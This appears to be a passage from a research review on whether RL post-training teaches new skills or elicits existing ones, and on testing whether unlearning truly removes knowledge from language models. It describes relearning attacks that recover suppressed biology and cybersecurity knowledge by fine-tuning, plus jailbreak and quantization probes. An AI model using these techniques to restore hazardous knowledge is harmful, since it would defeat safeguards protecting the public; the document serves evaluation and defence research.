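If a combination of old parts counts as a new skill, ordinary requests create new skills all the time. Someone who asks a chatbot for a limerick about the tax rules for beekeepers is probably asking for a combination that was not in its training data. If the model writes a good one, it has gained a new skill without any change to its weights, and it loses that skill when the conversation ends. Yuan and colleagues come close to this view, because they define new skills as strategies that solve previously unsolvable problems "through systematic combination of existing capabilities". Under that definition,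 their experiment can show that reinforcement learning teaches new skills, but someone who doesn't count combinations as new skills could accept all their results and still disagree.

A natural compromise is to call a combination new only if the model fails when told which steps to take. The limerick would then not count as new, because the model can write it on request. The three-function problems in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues would mostly count as new, because the prompts spell out which functions to apply and the model still failed 95% of the time. This fits how people talk about each other. We wouldn't say that a cook had learned a new skill each time she followed a new recipe, but we might if she had never managed to cook two dishes at once and now could.

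I think this is the best way to resolve the dilemma, but it brings back the question of which prompts to allow. Telling a model the steps might mean naming them, showing a worked example, or asking for one operation at a time and pasting each result into the next request. With the last method, Qu's models would probably have solved nearly every problem, since they could do F and G separately. The person pasting the results would supply the part the models lacked, though that part is small enough for a few lines of code to do.

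Training can also change what the parts are. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small network to simplify strings of symbols one step at a time, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. The network first became more reliable at the single steps. Then it began to merge several steps into one, and later reused the merged steps in other problems. The original network rarely solved some of these problems, even with far more attempts.

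They found much the same with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After training, it found valid shortened solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. Someone listing the trained model's basic skills might well include the merged steps, which were combinations of skills before training. Whether the next thing the model learns counts as a new skill or as elicited knowledge could therefore depend on whether the tester uses a list made before or after this training.

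### Naming a sequence and finding it

The dilemma is hard to resolve partly because "having all the parts" leaves out two quite different kinds of difficulty. Suppose a model can perform 1,000 basic operations, and a particular sequence of ten of them does something valuable. Picking one operation out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so specifying the whole sequence takes about 100 bits, which is less than 13 bytes.

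Finding the sequence can be hard, because there are 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ sequences of that length, or about 2^100. If the only way to test a sequence is to run it to the end, a blind search could take that many tries. At a billion tries a second, it would last over 30 trillion years, more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) starts from the same exponential growth and concludes that nobody could teach a system every combined task from scratch, so the system has to learn to combine basic skills from a few examples.

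This model is very close to the skill if we count bits, since a tiny program or a short prompt is enough to add what is missing, but hopelessly far from it if we count attempts. Both measurements are correct. If someone published the sequence tomorrow, nobody would have to search for it, although the model would not have changed. A developer who worries that users will share instructions should therefore count bits, while one who worries that a user will stumble on a dangerous procedure alone should count attempts.

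The two quantities are related because a model doesn't search blindly. If it has narrowed each of the ten choices down to two equally likely operations, it writes the right sequence on average once in 2^10, or 1,024, attempts. The model has then supplied 90 of the 100 bits needed. When reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers finds a long solution, the model must already have done most of the narrowing, since no training run could make close to 2^100 attempts. This is a good argument for calling such cases elicitation. But the narrowing might have happened earlier in the same training run, on easier problems, in which case the training partly explains the success.

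The number of bits is meaningful only when compared with the number needed to describe the skill to a model that lacks the operations. F and G are enough to turn any five-digit string into any other, because applying G seven times adds 21, which raises the digit by 1, and F brings each digit to the front in turn. So a model that knows F and G has all the parts it needs to turn a customer's account number into her five-digit PIN. But if the PIN is random, describing the right sequence takes on average at least log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. Telling the model the PIN takes the same number, so knowing F and G doesn't reduce the number of bits needed, and nobody would say that the model knew the PIN. In the other example, 100 bits might bring out a procedure that would take millions of bits to explain to a model without the 1,000 operations, and it is then fair to say that the model already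 had most of the procedure.

We can therefore judge a combination without deciding whether it is old or new in general. We compare how much it takes to specify the combination to a model that has the parts with how much it takes to teach the skill to a model that lacks them. The answer is a matter of degree, and it depends much less on which operations we count as basic. Someone who counts H as basic and someone who counts G as basic will describe the same procedure with sequences of different lengths, but each can translate the other's description by adding a short definition.

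In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, though, the model failed because it didn't carry out the instructions, usually by ignoring some of them. The prompts already named the functions and their order, so the difficulty of finding or naming them doesn't explain the failures. Training gave the model a habit of working through a nested expression from the inside out, passing each result along. The test used different functions from those in the training combinations, so the habit must apply to functions in general.

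That habit may not have been entirely new either. Llama 3.1 had presumably read a great deal of program code in pretraining, where nested function calls are common. To collect data for the first round of training, Yuan and colleagues had put each function's definition in the prompt and kept the model's correct solutions, so the model could already carry out the functions when it could see their definitions. One could test whether it could also combine them by putting the definitions of two or three functions in the prompt and asking the original model for the combination. If it did well, the later training probably taught it to combine remembered functions as it could already combine written ones. If it did badly, the case for a new skill would be stronger.

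### Whether the question is ill-posed

Qu calls the general question of whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities "ill-posed", and would instead ask what further training can achieve for a particular model and task, given what the model can already do. To answer this, Qu proposes taking two measurements before training. The first is how often the model already produces complete solutions within a practical number of attempts. The second is how reliably it performs the parts of the task when it doesn't have to combine them itself, which Qu scores by the weakest part.

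If a model often succeeds at both the parts and the complete task, Qu expects reinforcement learning to make existing solutions more common. If it does the parts reliably but rarely produces a complete solution, it needs help combining them, perhaps from worked examples or rewards for intermediate steps. If it rarely succeeds at either, it probably has to learn some of the parts first. If it solves the task but fails the tests of the parts, Qu advises suspecting the list of parts or the tests.

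Qu is right about the general question of whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities. The answer depends on the model being trained. Reinforcement learning did not improve a Qwen model that knew F and G, but it raised the same model's score from 6% to 45% when the model had also seen 100 combinations. Several of the papers that seem to contradict each other studied models in different conditions.

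But a question can depend on the circumstances and still have a definite answer in each case, as the one about the bridge does. So Qu's argument doesn't show that the question is ill-posed for a particular model. If it is, that is because the measurements depend on choices that the model doesn't determine. Qu acknowledges most of these choices. How often a model produces complete solutions depends on the sampling method and the number of attempts, and the score for the parts depends on how one divides the task. Dividing it more finely makes it more likely that one part will score badly and lower the total. Qu also has no principled way to choose the cut-offs between high and low.

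The measurements also didn't predict the results very well. All three models that had learned F and G separately had perfect scores on the parts and no complete solutions on the test problems, but one improved enormously and the other two didn't improve at all. A difference between them appeared only in a later look at Gemma's training logs. The models that had learned G only from 300 combinations scored close to zero on their weakest part, yet they improved more than two of the models that had mastered both operations. A handful of complete solutions predicted the gains from reinforcement learning better than perfect scores on the parts did. Qu concedes that the experiments don't yet show that measuring the parts adds anything.

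Qu's replacement question is still the better one, because people can check the answer. A laboratory can write down its measurements and its prediction, run the training and see whether the prediction was right, without first deciding what counts as new. The result will show what the training achieved, but anyone who wants to know whether the skill was already there will still have to choose a list of parts.

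Researchers can test a model on each operation in a chosen list, using a stated test for each, and on particular combinations of those operations. Running these tests before and after a given amount of training can show whether a model that performs the individual operations also performs the combinations at each point.

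## Unlearned facts that return after training on other facts

A model may be able to build a new skill out of old ones, but it can't work out one person's year of birth from other people's. If it gives the right year after training only on other people's birth years, it must have held some record of that year before that training. Deeb and Roger (2024) used this idea in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to test unlearning methods, which developers use to make a trained model lose particular knowledge, such as facts that would help with cyberattacks.

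An unlearned model that answers badly may have lost the facts, or it may still hold them and no longer produce them. To define the difference, Deeb and Roger consider what would have happened if a fact had been otherwise. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949, and the model had read that instead. If its weights after unlearning would then be predictably different, they still carry information about the date. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete when

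I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the measure from the debate over probes. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they needed a practical substitute.

### The logic of the test

The experimenter splits the unlearned facts at random into two sets, T and V, trains the unlearned model on T, and tests it on V.

Assume that neither T nor the unlearned weights contain any information about the answers in V. Training combines those weights with T and some random choices, such as the order of the examples. None of these depends on the answers in V, so the trained weights can't either. If every question has four equally likely options, the model will average 25% on V, however long the training lasts. A score reliably above 25% means that one of the assumptions is false, and if T contains no information about the answers, the unlearned weights must have contained some.

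This test therefore needs no limit on training, because no amount of training on T teaches the model V. Chance accuracy also serves as the cut-off, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose one.

Suppose a model has learned the birth years of 1,000 invented people, and its developers then apply an unlearning method. On four-option questions about 200 of these people, it now gets 27% right. The developers then train it on the birth years of the other 800, and it answers 140 of the same 200 questions correctly, or 70%. The probability of getting that many right by guessing is less than one in a trillion trillion. If the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, and knows a fraction k of them, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.70, so k is 0.6. Training on the other 800 people has brought back about 120 of the 200 facts.

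The developers also need a control, in this case a copy of the model from before it learned any of the birth years. After the same training on T, this copy gets 25% on V.

The control rules out the possibility that the model learned something from T that helps it answer V, even though T doesn't contain V's answers. For example, the correct option might usually be the longest, and the model could learn from T to choose it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about biology with possible uses in weapons. A model that had never seen the facts could also learn this habit from T. If the control had reached 65%, the other model's 70% would be poor evidence that it had kept any of the facts.

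A control can still miss some leaks. Suppose unlearning removed Anna's birth year from the model but not the fact that Anna and Ben are twins. If T includes Ben's birth year, the model can infer Anna's, although its weights didn't contain it. A control that wasn't trained on the fact that they are twins couldn't make this inference, and its answers would stay at chance. The control should therefore match the unlearned model in everything except the facts under test. Deeb and Roger's condition for choosing facts excludes the twins, because it requires that nobody could guess one fact from the others together with the rest of the training data.

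### What the first experiments recovered

Deeb and Roger mainly used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Three of their datasets tested facts the model had learned in pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, academic questions from MMLU sorted into categories with little in common, and questions about biology and computer security from the WMDP benchmark. For a fourth, they invented names, gave each a random birth year, and fine-tuned the model to learn them. T had 628 questions and V had 157.

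They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to assign lower probability to the target facts while keeping the probability of other text high. RMU disrupts the model's activations when it processes text on the target topic. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. In the main results, the model's accuracy on other knowledge fell by no more than 5%.

Their measure of recovery was

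recovery rate = (unlearned model's score on V after training on T) / (original model's score on V after the same training)

For the pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This somewhat overstates how much came back, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model in the invented example scored 80%, the recovery rate would be 70/80, or 87.5%, but a model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%. Measured from chance, the recovery is (70 − 25)/(80 − 25), or 82%, which is still most of the knowledge.

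Stronger unlearning didn't stop the facts from returning. In one experiment, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on other knowledge fell to 25%, but the model still did well on the historical dates after training on T.

For the invented birth years, recovery was again high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned by fine-tuning are stored less deeply and are easier to remove. They ran a control only for this set, using a model that had never learned the birth years. After training on T, it scored at most 31.2%, or about 49 correct answers, compared with about 39 expected from guessing. Luck may explain much of the excess, since this was the best score they could get.

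The RMU result on birth years is therefore the cleanest, because the facts were independent by design, the control's accuracy stayed low, and the unlearned answers returned. The dates and the WMDP questions matter more in practice, but controlling for them would require a model pretrained without those facts.

They also checked whether the test can find selectively hidden facts. They taught a model the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so that the facts stayed in the weights. The unlearning targeted only some of the people, and the model's score on their birth years fell to 35%. Training on T brought it back up to 83%.

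Independence is hard to achieve even in invented data. An early version of the birth-year set accidentally included a few names twice, with different years, and training on T then recovered the unlearned facts. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, training on T no longer recovered the facts for two of the three methods. They don't explain why a few duplicates mattered so much. To get independent facts from the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and computer security, they kept only 785, although they say most of the ones they dropped would have been fine.

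### Newer removal methods

Later methods do much better on this test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues repeated it with Llama 3.1 in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). The table shows the percentage of correct answers for RMU and for the best combination of newer techniques, before and after training on T.

| Facts | Original model | RMU | RMU, then T | Newer method | Newer method, then T |
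|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Historical dates | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

RMU again only hid most of the knowledge it seemed to remove. After the newer method, the biology score stayed close to chance, but the facts could still be in the weights, because a method may pass this test just by making recovery slow. Xiao and colleagues found that older methods mainly change activations along the directions of highest variance, and that retraining easily reverses those changes. They designed their method to act on the other directions. According to their simplified analysis, a direction with a hundredth of the variance takes about 100 times as many training steps to recover. They also argue that retraining may never restore some of these directions, but even that would show only that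 this kind of retraining can't recover the facts.

If one method fails to recover knowledge from a model, that is little evidence that the knowledge is gone. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes an unlearned model in a state that it classes as reversible forgetting, yet paraphrased questions, a jailbreak prompt, five worked examples and storing the weights at lower precision all failed to bring the knowledge back.

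How recovery is measured also matters. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) measures it as the score after training on T minus the score before it. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, one method's score rose from 31.7% to 43.3% on computer security, and another's rose from 20.2% to 37.2%. The first method has the smaller gain but leaves the model with more correct answers. The final score, compared with a control's, is better evidence of what the weights held than the gain is.

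*Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrains models on some of the unlearned facts and tests them on the rest. It also tries retraining on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, which makes leaks from T less likely. These examples have no special connection to the unlearned facts, so if the facts return, the examples are unlikely to have taught them.

### Models that never read the facts

O'Brien and colleagues came close to providing the missing control for pretrained facts. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents about the biology in WMDP-Bio. They also suppressed this knowledge in the ordinary model with circuit breaking, the technique used for the tougher password locks.

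After further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to the suppressed biology, the circuit-broken model quickly regained its ability to answer the biology questions, while the filtered models didn't improve. Both kinds of model were trained on the same text, so the circuit-broken model must have got the answers from what it had learned in pretraining.

The filtered models also showed only limited improvement after up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text on the relevant biology, whereas models with suppressed knowledge regained it in far fewer steps. The text included papers from which the test questions came, so improvement wouldn't have shown that a model already knew the answers. But the limited improvement is good evidence that the filtered models lacked much of this knowledge at the start.

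O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering had only deprived the models of practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained an ordinary and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing those that matched their list of biology terms. On questions that are hard to guess from the options alone, the ordinary model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%, leaving the gap almost unchanged.

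The filtered model's score of 33.9% is above chance. It may be able to guess some answers by comparing the options, since the filtered models fell to chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filter may also have missed something. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted material often turns up in harmless documents, and that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) adds that so much text is hard to label well. A filtered model is therefore a useful control, but we can't assume it has none of the knowledge the filter was meant to remove.

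### Why skills are harder to test

The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. They lacked facts about biology but could still understand text about it. Filtering can remove a fact because only a few documents state it, but a model learns a skill such as reading comprehension from nearly all of its training text.

The reasoning behind T and V also fails for skills. Suppose T and V contain different multiplication problems. The answer to 34 × 27, a problem in V, doesn't appear in T, but the rule for finding it is the one used for every answer in T. A model that had never multiplied could learn the rule from T, so a high score on V doesn't show that the weights contained the rule before training on T. Deeb and Roger accept that their test doesn't cover skills, and they removed WMDP questions that required working out what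 a piece of code does.

Comparing the unlearned model with a control trained without the skill partly solves this problem. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compares how quickly unlearned models relearn multiplication and division, or Korean, with how quickly a model fully retrained without them learns them. Suppose that 20 multiplication problems bring an unlearned model to 80% and a control to 30%. Those problems evidently weren't enough to teach the control, so the unlearned model probably kept something that helped. But after 2,000 problems, both might score 95%. Unlike a control for facts, which stays at chance however much it trains on T, a control for a skill catches up, so the size of the gap depends on the training budget the experimenter chooses.

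It is also unclear what the control should leave out. Removing only multiplication tables would leave prices, areas and interest rates, from which a model might learn to multiply. Removing all of those would make the control worse at reading numerical problems, which might then explain the gap. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) uses a related distinction between removing the influence of particular data and removing a broader concept. These are almost the same task for an invented birth year, but very different tasks for multiplication.

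Even with a well-chosen control, the speed of relearning can be a misleading measure of what a model knows. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on text with most medical documents filtered out. In some of these models, they also suppressed medical knowledge by adding training steps at regular intervals that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how many word fragments of medical papers each model had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered text. Among models with about one billion weights, the one that was only filtered needed 0.10 million word fragments, while the one that was also suppressed needed 2.09 million. Since the filtered model had read hardly any medical text, the extra steps more likely made medicine harder to learn than removed much medical knowledge.

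Fast learning doesn't prove prior knowledge either. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that a model whose output contains no information about the right answers can still learn them in one training step. They also show that two sets of weights that give identical outputs can relearn at different speeds, so speed depends partly on how the model is parameterized. This doesn't affect a positive result with independent facts, which depends on the model's score and not on how quickly the model reached it, but comparisons of skills usually rely on learning curves alone.

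Comparing a model with a control that lacks the skill can still be persuasive when the gap between them is very large and they are otherwise alike, as in the experiment with multiplication lessons. But whether the gap reflects the skill or only a readiness to learn it depends on what the control lacked.

Retraining a model on some facts after unlearning, then testing it on others, can show whether its weights held information about the tested facts before the retraining. This works only if nobody could infer the tested facts from the retraining data combined with the model's other knowledge.
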